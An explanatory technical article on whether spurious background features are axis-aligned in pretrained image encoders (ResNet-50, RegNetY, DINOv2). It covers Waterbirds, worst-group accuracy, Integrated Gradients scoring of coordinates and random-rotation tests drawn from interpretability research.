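# Are spurious features axis-aligned in pretrained image encoders? Random-rotation tests on ResNet-50, RegNetY and DINOv2

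## Spurious features, coordinates and the meaning of "axis-aligned"

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers. Developers usually train one on a very large collection of images and then reuse its output for other tasks, such as telling one kind of bird from another. The numbers also contain information about the lake or forest behind the bird, and a classifier that uses them can come to depend on it. If the background information is confined to a few of the numbers, developers can delete those and keep the rest. But when it is spread across mixtures of many numbers, deleting some of them either leaves background information in or removes some of the information about the bird.

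*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023), an ICML workshop paper, tests this on three pretrained encoders. The researchers scored each coordinate of an encoder's representation by how much it depended on bird pixels and how much on background pixels, then trained classifiers on only the best-scoring coordinates. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the representations, to see whether the original coordinates worked better than the rotated ones.

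### Coordinates and directions

An image's representation is a list of d numbers, z = (z₁, z₂, …, z_d). For ResNet-50, the convolutional network used in most experiments on this subject, d is 2,048. Each number is a coordinate, also called a neuron in the literature.

When d = 2, a representation is a point in the plane, say z = (3, 1). Weighting its coordinates by 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which is how far the point lies along the arrow from the origin to (0.6, 0.8). Any such weighted combination of coordinates is a direction. A single coordinate is a direction with only one non-zero weight. For example, the weights (1, 0) give z₁.

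A basis is the set of axes used to measure coordinates, and the same point can have different coordinates in different bases. For example, a surveyor can give a house's position in metres east and north, or in metres along and across a diagonal street, and the two numbers will differ even though the house hasn't moved. An encoder's native basis is the set of axes in which the network outputs z. A rotation turns the axes but preserves every distance and angle between points.

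A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and picks the label from the sign of the total. Training adjusts these weights and leaves the encoder frozen. In two dimensions, the boundary between the labels is a straight line, and rotating the axes doesn't move it. So a linear classifier that can use all the coordinates can make the same decisions in every basis. The choice of axes matters only when the classifier is restricted to some of the coordinates.

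A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but, unlike a core feature, does not determine it. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) gives the example of separating waterbirds from landbirds, where feather colour and webbed feet are core features and water scenery is the spurious one.

A feature is axis-aligned if its direction lies along one coordinate or a few. Alignment is a matter of degree. If the weights of a direction are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, each square is that coordinate's share of the direction. The shares are 100% and 0% for the direction (1, 0), and 36% and 64% for (0.6, 0.8). In a direction spread evenly over the 2,048 coordinates of ResNet-50, each coordinate has a share of less than 0.05%, so deleting ten or twenty of them would remove less than 1% of the total.

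### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Nearly all the evidence comes from one artificial dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection labelled by species, and pasting them onto scenes from Places. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

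Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a method for working without group labels, gives their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

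A rule based only on the background, "water means waterbird, land means landbird", correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and exactly half of the test images. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation and test sets because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Some of the birds are mislabeled, and most experiments use the labels without correcting them.

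Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the accuracy on whichever group fares worst. Take a small test set of 100 images and a classifier with these results:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Waterbird on water | 10 | 9 | 90% |

It gets 85 of the 100 right, so its plain accuracy is 85%, but its WGA is 50%. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set when they compute the average, and waterbirds on land make up barely 1% of that set. With those weights, the same classifier's average accuracy is about 94.6%. Average accuracies are therefore comparable only between papers that use the same weights, whereas WGA doesn't use weights.

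The gap can be wide. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to minimise average error and reached 97.3% average test accuracy with a WGA of 60.0%. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. Ghosal and colleagues tested the dependence more directly by pasting the same bird onto a water scene and a land scene and measuring how often a correct prediction stayed correct after the swap. It did so for 93.9% of the pairs with a vision transformer pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k collection, and for 71.9% with the same architecture pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k.

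### Readable, concentrated, removable

Talk of "background neurons" tends to run three claims together:

- The background is readable: some linear classifier can recover it from z.
- The background is concentrated: its direction lies along a few coordinates.
- The background is removable by deletion: once those few coordinates are gone, no linear classifier can recover it from the rest.

There is good evidence that linear classifiers can read spurious features from an encoder's representation. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained linear classifiers to predict the background instead of the bird from a ResNet-50's representation, and reached about 91% accuracy in the worst group. That network had already been trained on Waterbirds, but across the models they compared, such training had no consistent effect on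 how easily the background could be read. Darbinyan and colleagues also report that a linear layer predicts both the bird and the background well from their frozen encoders.

None of this is relevant to concentration or removal, as a two-coordinate example shows. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and b be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Suppose an encoder outputs z₁ = y + b and z₂ = y − b.

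| Image | y | b | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |

The background and the bird can both be recovered exactly from the two coordinates, since (z₁ − z₂)/2 = b and (z₁ + z₂)/2 = y, and a classifier on both coordinates has a WGA of 100%. But the background is spread equally across the coordinates rather than concentrated in one. If z₂ is deleted, z₁ still identifies the background in half of the groups, because −2 occurs only on land and +2 only on water. However, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land both have z₁ = 0, so any classifier must give them the same label. That label is wrong for one of the two groups, and WGA drops to 0%. Deleting z₁ instead also reduces WGA to 0%.

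Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates y from the background b. The new coordinates are (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which equals √2 · y, and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which equals √2 · b. The four points have not moved relative to one another, but deleting the second coordinate now removes the background completely and leaves y intact.

A feature can also be concentrated in one coordinate without being removable by deleting that coordinate. Suppose a different encoder has three coordinates, z₁ = y + 0.1b, z₂ = b and z₃ = y. About 99% of the background's direction lies in z₂, but if z₂ is deleted, 10 × (z₁ − z₃) still equals b exactly. In a real network, noise might hide such a weak signal, but a classifier fitted without a penalty on large weights, as in Darbinyan and colleagues, can still use it. Training a new background classifier on the remaining coordinates would test removal directly. Darbinyan and colleagues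 instead measure the WGA of a bird classifier, which is less direct because that classifier may ignore background information that is still there.

### A reason to align, and actual alignment

It is not obvious why a feature should lie along an axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks, distinguishes between whether features have a reason to align with the axes and whether they actually do. Its example of a case with no such reason is the word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word in a language model. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that come next by the inverse of M, the two changes cancel. The model computes exactly what it did before, although each coordinate now holds something different, so nothing in the model favours one set of axes over another.

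That changes if the network treats each coordinate separately, for instance by setting every negative one to zero. The trick with M then no longer works in general, because zeroing and mixing in one order gives a different result from the other order. Elhage and colleagues call a basis that something in the network singles out in this way a privileged basis, and hold that only there does it make sense to ask what a single neuron stands for. (Whether the final layer of a given encoder has one depends on its architecture and training.)

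Features can fail to align with coordinates even in a privileged basis. One reason is what Elhage and colleagues call superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In one of their toy networks, five features had to share two coordinates. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, training arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and the axes are 90 degrees apart, so at most one of the five can lie on an axis. A coordinate in such a network responds to several unrelated features and is called polysemantic.

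Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned when every feature's direction has only one non-zero entry, and partially aligned when every direction has few. These definitions apply to all of a network's features together. Requiring only spurious features to be axis-aligned is a narrower condition and easier to satisfy, because the background could be encoded in a few coordinates even if no other feature's direction is aligned with the axes.

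### What hangs on the answer

If spurious features are axis-aligned, cleaning up an encoder is easy to do and explain. One looks at the images that activate each coordinate most and removes the coordinates that track the background, without changing the encoder itself. If the features are not axis-aligned, the same procedure produces convincing but wrong explanations. In the two-coordinate example, z₁ is highest for waterbirds on water, so its top images would show ducks on lakes. Someone looking at them could call z₁ a water neuron or a waterbird neuron, and each name would be half right. Someone who thought it was a water neuron would delete it and expect WGA to rise, but WGA would fall to zero. The Waterbirds training images make this mistake easy, because 95% of their waterbirds are on water.

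Information about the bird is present in z. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the skewed training set, then replaced its last layer, a linear classifier, with one fitted on validation images drawn equally from all four groups. The smallest validation group has 133 images, so each balanced set holds only 532. WGA rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while the training-weighted average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In a related experiment without retraining, a network trained on images in which background and bird always matched had a WGA of 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when plain grey replaced the background. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

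Izmailov and colleagues saw a similar rise, from 68.8% to 91.1%. The starting figure for a conventionally trained ResNet-50 varies widely between papers, so a gain is best measured against the baseline in the same paper. Izmailov and colleagues also reached 88.2% by training only a new last layer on a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on ImageNet and had never trained on Waterbirds. This is their closest result to the setting of Darbinyan and colleagues. They also warn against reading too much into high scores on Waterbirds, because many of its bird types are already classes in the larger ImageNet-22k dataset.

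However, last-layer retraining gives little evidence about axis alignment. It reweights directions, and without a penalty on the weights it could do so equally well in any basis. Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Because this penalty depends on the axes, their classifier prunes some coordinates. Even so, a high WGA does not show whether a rotated copy of z would have worked just as well.

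For some time it was unclear why last-layer retraining works so well. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first hypothesized that ordinary training squeezes the representations of each class towards a single point, that the common groups determine where the point lies, and that retraining on fresh images then finds the boundary with the widest margin. But the squeezing did not set in within the usual length of training, and the retrained layer approached the widest-margin boundary extremely slowly. They then varied the ratio of rare to common groups between 0.05 and 1, in both the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining helped substantially only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data. They do not establish how better balance shifts weight from the background to the bird.

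## Scoring each coordinate by where it looks

Before deleting coordinates, one has to decide which ones to delete. Darbinyan and colleagues do this in six steps:

1. Segment the bird in every training image.
2. For every coordinate and image, compute an attribution map, which gives each pixel a number for its contribution to the coordinate's value.
3. Take the average absolute attribution on bird pixels and subtract the average on background pixels.
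4. Average the result over all training images. This is the coordinate's foreground score.
5. Sort the coordinates by score and keep the top N.
6. Train a linear classifier on those N coordinates and measure its WGA on the test set.

The score uses no labels for the bird or the background, but it requires a mask for each of the 4,795 training images, with 1 for bird pixels and 0 for the rest. The researchers made the masks with Detic, an object detector that covers about twenty thousand classes. They checked the masks by eye and found them close to ideal. The most common error, though rare, was a mask that also covered other birds in the background. This probably does little harm, since a coordinate that responds to birds will respond to these other birds too. Test images need no masks, because the classifier uses the representation of the whole image.

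### Integrated Gradients

For the attribution maps, the researchers used Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced to explain a network's predictions. It works for any function F that turns an image into a single number, so F can be one coordinate of z. The user picks a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of content. The attribution of pixel p in image x is then

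IGₚ(x) = (xₚ − x′ₚ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₚ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the image. At each α, the gradient measures how much F would change if pixel p changed slightly. The formula averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change.

A one-pixel example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows why the gradient at the image itself isn't enough. Let F rise linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the gradient at the input is 0, wrongly suggesting that the pixel had no effect. Along the path from baseline to input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in F. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

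A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With three equal steps in the example, the gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other two, so the attribution is 0.67. With 51 steps it is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to about F(x) − F(x′). Captum, the open-source library that Darbinyan and colleagues used, can report the discrepancy as a "convergence delta", according to its *Integrated Gradients* page.

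Darbinyan and colleagues give neither their baseline nor their number of steps. Captum's defaults are 50 steps and a baseline of zeros, according to its *Neuron Attribution* page. Zero means black for raw pixels, but a greyish tone for the many encoders that first subtract an average colour from the image. A pixel that equals the baseline gets no attribution, whatever the network does with it, so with a black baseline a crow's dark plumage would get little attribution and a gull's white plumage a lot. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* advises users to choose the baseline with care, and lists black, white and the average of the two as common choices for images.

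The method is also linear, and the rotation test depends on this. If G = aF₁ + bF₂, then the attribution map of G is a times the map of F₁ plus b times the map of F₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that Integrated Gradients is the only baseline method satisfying a set of axioms that includes linearity and completeness. Each coordinate of a rotated representation is a weighted sum of the original ones, so its maps can be computed from theirs without running the encoder again. The scores can't be combined this way because they use absolute values. If a pixel has attribution 5 for z₁ and −5 for z₂, its attribution for 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ is 3 − 4 = −1. The absolute value is 1, but combining the original absolute values with the same weights would give 7.

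### The foreground score

For coordinate i and image x, the score is

sᵢ(x) = (mean of |aᵢ| over bird pixels) − (mean of |aᵢ| over background pixels)

where aᵢ is the attribution map. Averaging sᵢ(x) over the training images gives sᵢ. Darbinyan and colleagues call this quantity "spuriousness", which is misleading, because a high value means that the coordinate depends more on the bird. The coordinates with the highest "spuriousness" are the ones they keep.

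Take an image of 100 pixels, 20 of them bird, and three invented coordinates:

| Coordinate | Total on bird | Total on background | Mean on bird | Mean on background | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| B | 2 | 24 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| C | 6 | 16 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

If these scores held across the training set and N were 2, the procedure would keep A and C and delete B. It would keep C even though most of C's attribution falls on the background, because the score compares per-pixel averages and the background is four times as large as the bird.

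The score also depends on the scale of each coordinate. If the encoder scaled A down tenfold, A's attributions would shrink by the same factor, its score would drop to +0.04, and C would rank above it. A linear classifier without a penalty on large weights could make the same decisions by giving A a weight ten times as large, so the ranking partly reflects a difference in scale that doesn't affect the classifier's decisions. Dividing each score by the coordinate's total attribution would remove this effect, but the published formula doesn't include that step.

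Averaging over the training set also distorts the scores, because only 1,241 of the 4,795 images (26%) have water backgrounds. A coordinate that scores −0.2 on water scenes and 0 on land scenes averages about −0.05. A coordinate that responds just as strongly to forests, and not to water, averages about −0.15 and ranks well below it, although both are equally informative about the background. Averaging within each group first would give them the same score, but it requires group labels.

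### The cost

Every coordinate needs its own map for every image. Captum accepts a range of neurons at once, but it then returns the attribution of their sum. The table assumes 50 integration steps per map:

| Encoder | Coordinates | Attribution maps | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 9.8 million | 491 million |
| RegNetY | 7,392 | 35.4 million | 1.8 billion |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 768 | 3.7 million | 184 million |

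Darbinyan and colleagues give 786 coordinates for DINOv2 in their text, apparently a misprint, since their figure has 768. Storing the ResNet-50 maps at 224 × 224 pixels and four bytes per number would take about 2 terabytes. Processing one image at a time is easier, because each image's 2,048 maps take up only about 400 megabytes and can be discarded after being scored in both the native and the rotated basis.

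### Other ways to rank coordinates

The foreground score measures where in the image a coordinate gets its value, but not what the value distinguishes. A coordinate that tracks how bright or blurred the scenery is, without separating land from water, would score low, but deleting it would not improve WGA. The score also uses absolute values, so opposite effects don't cancel. If one part of the background raises a coordinate by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the score counts 10 units of background attribution even though the net effect is zero.

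**Correlation with the background label** directly measures how closely a coordinate tracks the background. It needs a land or water label for each image and a single pass through the encoder, with no masks or gradients. However, bird and background nearly always match in the Waterbirds training set. Based on the group sizes, a perfect bird coordinate, +1 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird, has a correlation of 0.87 with the background. Deleting the coordinates most correlated with the background would therefore remove it among the first. Weighting the four groups equally reduces its correlation to zero, but gives the 56 waterbirds on land a quarter of the total weight. Scoring coordinates one at a time also misses background information that only emerges when several are combined.

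**The weights of a linear background classifier** do take combinations of coordinates into account, but a large weight doesn't mean that a coordinate contains the background. Suppose z₁ = y + b and z₂ = y, where y is the bird and b the background. The classifier recovers b as z₁ − z₂, so z₂ gets as large a weight as z₁, even though it only serves to cancel the bird. Like the foreground score, the weights also depend on units. RegNetY has more coordinates than there are training images, so many different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well.

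**Overlap with labelled concepts** names each coordinate by measuring how much the image regions where it is most active overlap with regions that annotators have labelled "water", "tree" or "wing". This needs detailed annotations and can only find concepts that the annotators labelled.

People can also judge what each coordinate responds to. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, showed crowd workers the images that most activated a neuron, along with heatmaps and versions altered to amplify the feature. Five workers then judged whether the neuron responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. For the five most predictive neurons in each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, they classed 4,370 pairs of class and neuron as core and 630 as spurious. In a follow-up, workers confirmed that the heatmaps highlighted the same visual attribute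 across many images for 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious ones, so human judgement may be less reliable for spurious neurons. The study also used a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because earlier work had found such networks easier to interpret. An ordinary encoder might be harder to label.

One of their neurons, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for the classes Alpine ibex, ski and marmot, but core for mountain, valley and volcano. So whether a coordinate is spurious depends on the task. The masks build the task into the foreground score by defining the bird as the part that matters.

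Waterbirds allows a more direct measure that Darbinyan and colleagues did not use. Ghosal and colleagues used pairs of images that show the same bird on water and on land. With such pairs, one could compare how much each coordinate changes between backgrounds with how much it varies between birds. This isolates the difference between land and water, and takes two encoder passes per pair and no gradients. It requires cut-out birds, which are easy to get for Waterbirds but harder for ordinary photographs, and pasting can leave artificial edges.

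### Attribution in vision transformers

Swapping backgrounds would be most useful for DINOv2, because Integrated Gradients works less well in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. In ResNet-50, the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients attribution fell inside the box around the object in 92% of images. In the transformer ViT-B/16, it did so in 64%, barely more than the 61% for a random pixel.

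The boxes are large, so the researchers also measured the share of total attribution that fell within the object's exact outline, which covers 18% of the image on average. For this they used the gradient at the image multiplied by the pixel values, a simpler relative of Integrated Gradients. The share was 44% in ResNet-50 and 31% in ViT-B/16. When these shares are converted to averages per pixel, as in the foreground score, the object received roughly 3.6 times as much attribution as the background in ResNet-50 and twice as much in ViT-B/16.

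Some of this gap could be real, since a network may use the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2017 that when attributions fall outside the object, it is hard to tell whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. But *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) provides independent evidence against the method and traces the problem to operations that most classical convolutional networks lack. One is LayerNorm, which divides a set of numbers by their own standard deviation. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output unchanged, so multiplying the inputs by their gradients and adding up gives zero, even though the output depends entirely on those inputs. In theory, Integrated Gradients should avoid this because of completeness. In practice, the 50-step sum missed the required total in all seven transformers that Mehri and colleagues tested, and they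 prove that no fixed number of steps can rule out such errors. At finding the object's outline, Integrated Gradients scored 43.3 on average, against 38.3 for random attributions.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes a further source of noise. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, and the patches and the attention between them leave grid-like patterns in pixel-level maps. These patterns are much the same from image to image. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that every earlier method fails on at least one family of vision transformers. These studies mostly explain class predictions, not single coordinates of DINOv2, so they make noisy scores likely for those coordinates but don't measure the noise.

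High-norm patch tokens are a more specific possible source of error. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that in large DINOv2 models, about 2% of tokens have norms roughly ten times those of the others. Most of these tokens are in uniform background areas, but they contain information about the whole image. A linear classifier given one such token identified the bird species in CUB, the dataset that supplies the birds in Waterbirds, with 84.9% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary patch token. A map that assigned importance to tokens would therefore attribute information about the bird to the background. Integrated Gradients may avoid this error because it traces the computation back to the pixels.

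Later work disagrees somewhat about what these tokens contain. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) ties their features more to background texture than to objects, and finds that removing those features has little effect. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) attributes the tokens to a small set of neurons and links them to noisy attention maps.

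But the ViT-B/14 that Darbinyan and colleagues tested is probably too small to have high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues found them in DINOv2 only from the Large size upwards. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the analysis and found them in small models of other families, but again not in the Base size of DINOv2. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied versions of DINOv2 with extra tokens for global information. The image-level output closely matched one computed from the patches alone in the small and base models, but not in the large and giant models. High-norm tokens are therefore a poor explanation for problems in the ViT-B/14, though they would be a concern if someone repeated the test on a larger DINOv2.

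The general noise is still a concern because it adds similar amounts to the bird and background averages of every coordinate, which pushes the ranking towards a random one. Darbinyan and colleagues report that scores vary less across DINOv2's neurons than across ResNet-50's, and take this as evidence that no DINOv2 neuron is purely spurious or purely core. But noisy maps would also narrow the spread, as would an encoder that outputs smaller numbers. Selection by score could therefore fail in DINOv2 because the scores are unreliable, even if such neurons exist.

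### The classifier

Darbinyan and colleagues train every linear classifier with L-BFGS and without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. L-BFGS is an optimiser that uses the whole training set at each step and estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. For a standard linear classifier, every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, so the outcome depends little on chance.

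Without a penalty, though, a classifier with enough coordinates can fit every training image by exploiting accidental details. RegNetY's 7,392 coordinates are more than enough for 4,795 images. Keeping only 50 coordinates limits overfitting whatever those coordinates contain, so a rise in WGA after selection may not come entirely from removing the background. A rotated copy of the representation, cut down to the same N, is a fairer comparison than the full representation.

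The researchers also warn that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of images, can find drastically different classifiers, some with higher WGA, especially if training stops before the loss has levelled off (early stopping). They leave the analysis to future work. A likely reason is that the weights start small and grow fastest along the directions in which the representations vary most, so early stopping keeps the classifier from relying on directions in which they vary little. Early stopping might therefore provide some of the benefit of deleting coordinates without deleting any.

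## Rotating the representation and repeating the selection

Deleting low-scoring coordinates may raise WGA even if the encoder's own axes aren't special. In any set of axes, some coordinates will depend more on the bird than others, and keeping those might work just as well. Repeating the selection on a randomly rotated copy of the representation tests whether the original axes work better. This test is older than the work on spurious features and comes from a dispute about whether single neurons are meaningful.

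### Do random directions mean as much as neurons?

In the early 2010s, researchers often interpreted a neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same for random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They ranked held-out images by a randomly weighted sum of all the coordinates of a layer's output, rather than by a single coordinate. In both a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron. For example, one neuron responded most strongly to digits with a straight diagonal stroke, and one random direction to digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that a network's own axes are no better than random ones for inspecting a layer.

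Their evidence was a few rows of images, judged by eye. Later work on text shows that such judgements are weak evidence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set was either random or made up of the sentences that most activated some neuron or direction of BERT, a language model, and the annotators were not told which. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), 27 of 33 random directions (82%) and only 4 of 29 random sets (14%).

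But the patterns depended on the dataset. One neuron's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora, and mostly descriptions of historical events with dates when they came from Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Similarly, if an image encoder places images of ducks on lakes close together, some random directions would have them as their top images without representing ducks or lakes.

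### Counting detectors before and after a rotation

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a count. They assembled Broden, a dataset in which annotators had outlined 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts and materials. For each unit of a convolutional layer, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the outlines of every concept, dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 500 and the overlap is 100, the ratio is 100/1,400, or 0.07. They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

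They applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. If most directions in the layer correspond to some concept, as Szegedy and colleagues' result suggests, a rotation should change which concepts have detectors but not how many. If training has aligned concepts with units, the number of concepts with detectors should fall. After a random rotation, it fell by 80%.

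The rotation destroyed no information. If the first part of the network computes f(x) and the rest applies g, the original prediction is g(f(x)). After a rotation by the matrix Q, the first part outputs Qf(x), and multiplying by the transpose of Q before applying g gives exactly the same prediction. In the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated input. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the last three layers from scratch. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, and afterwards it was 51.9% without a rotation and 51.7% with one. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which had more detectors before rotation.

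One of their examples helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. The top images for a rotated unit that detected heads looked highly consistent, but top images are a tiny, unrepresentative sample, and across the whole dataset the unit matched the outlines of heads less well.

The fixed threshold behind the 80% figure exaggerates some changes, because a detector drops out of the count if its ratio falls from 0.05 to 0.03. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks, but the percentage could still differ. The figure also measures only how many concepts match single units, so a layer could lose most of its detectors in a rotation even if its background information had never been aligned with the axes.

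### Partial rotations

Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer partway, using fractional powers Q^α, with α ranging from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). In two dimensions, if Q turns the plane by 90 degrees, Q^0.5 turns it by 45. In more dimensions, a rotation splits into separate turns in mutually perpendicular planes, 128 of them for 256 units, each with its own angle. The Schur decomposition finds these planes, and Q^α multiplies every angle by α. The number of detectors declined as α grew.

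Equal steps in α don't remove equal amounts of alignment. In a large random rotation, the angles are spread about evenly between −180 and 180 degrees. The weight of an old coordinate in the new coordinate that takes its place is then about the average of cos(αθ) over those angles, which is sin(πα)/(πα). Squaring the weight gives the old coordinate's share:

| α | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
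| 0.25 | 0.90 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 1 | about 0 | about 0% |

A quarter rotation therefore preserves most of the alignment. If performance collapsed at α = 0.05, where the share is still about 99%, the cause would more likely be a bug than a loss of alignment.

The same technique has since spread to language models. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each unit of one model with the most correlated unit of another on a set of training sentences, then measured the correlation on other sentences. They compared a small model, Pythia-160M, with each of the other models in a set from six families. The average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full rotation, and it declined with α in every pair. They also matched model units with brain activity in people reading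 the same sentences. There a full rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. These differences are much less dramatic than the loss of 80% of AlexNet's detectors, although the measures aren't comparable. A basis can be reliably better than random and still only slightly better. (It can also be far from the best possible basis, as de Varda and colleagues found.)

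### Drawing the rotation and rerunning the selection

Darbinyan and colleagues kept the random rotation but replaced the count of detectors with the WGA of a bird classifier. With a standard way of drawing the matrix, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fill a d × d matrix A with independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. Factor it as A = QR, where Q is orthogonal (its transpose is its inverse) and R has only zeros below the diagonal.
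3. Wherever a diagonal entry of R is negative, flip the signs in the corresponding column of Q.
4. Replace every representation z, in the training and test sets alike, with Qz.
5. Recompute the attribution maps and the foreground scores for the new coordinates.
6. Keep the N coordinates with the highest scores, train a new linear classifier on them and measure its WGA.

The rotation gap at N is the WGA with N native coordinates minus the WGA with N rotated ones. It is positive when the native axes are better for this kind of selection. Darbinyan and colleagues found a positive gap for small N in two of their three encoders.

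The third step is easy to forget, but it ensures that Q is drawn uniformly, so that no orientation is more likely than another. This means that UQ must have the same distribution as Q for any fixed orthogonal matrix U. The Gaussian matrix A has this property, because its probability density depends only on the sum of its squared entries, and multiplying by U doesn't change that sum. But the factorisation A = QR isn't unique, since flipping the signs in a column of Q and in the matching row of R gives the same product. Mezzadri, in *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups*, shows that requiring a positive diagonal in R solves this problem by leaving only one factorisation. The factorisation of UA is then (UQ)R, and since A and UA have the same distribution, so do Q and UQ.

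Standard software instead chooses the signs for numerical stability. With the usual convention, the top-left entry of Q is never positive, whereas in a uniform draw it is positive half the time. Mezzadri demonstrated the error on 10,000 random 50 × 50 matrices, using the complex-valued counterpart of rotations. The angles of their eigenvalues should be spread evenly around the circle, but they were visibly uneven until Mezzadri applied the correction.

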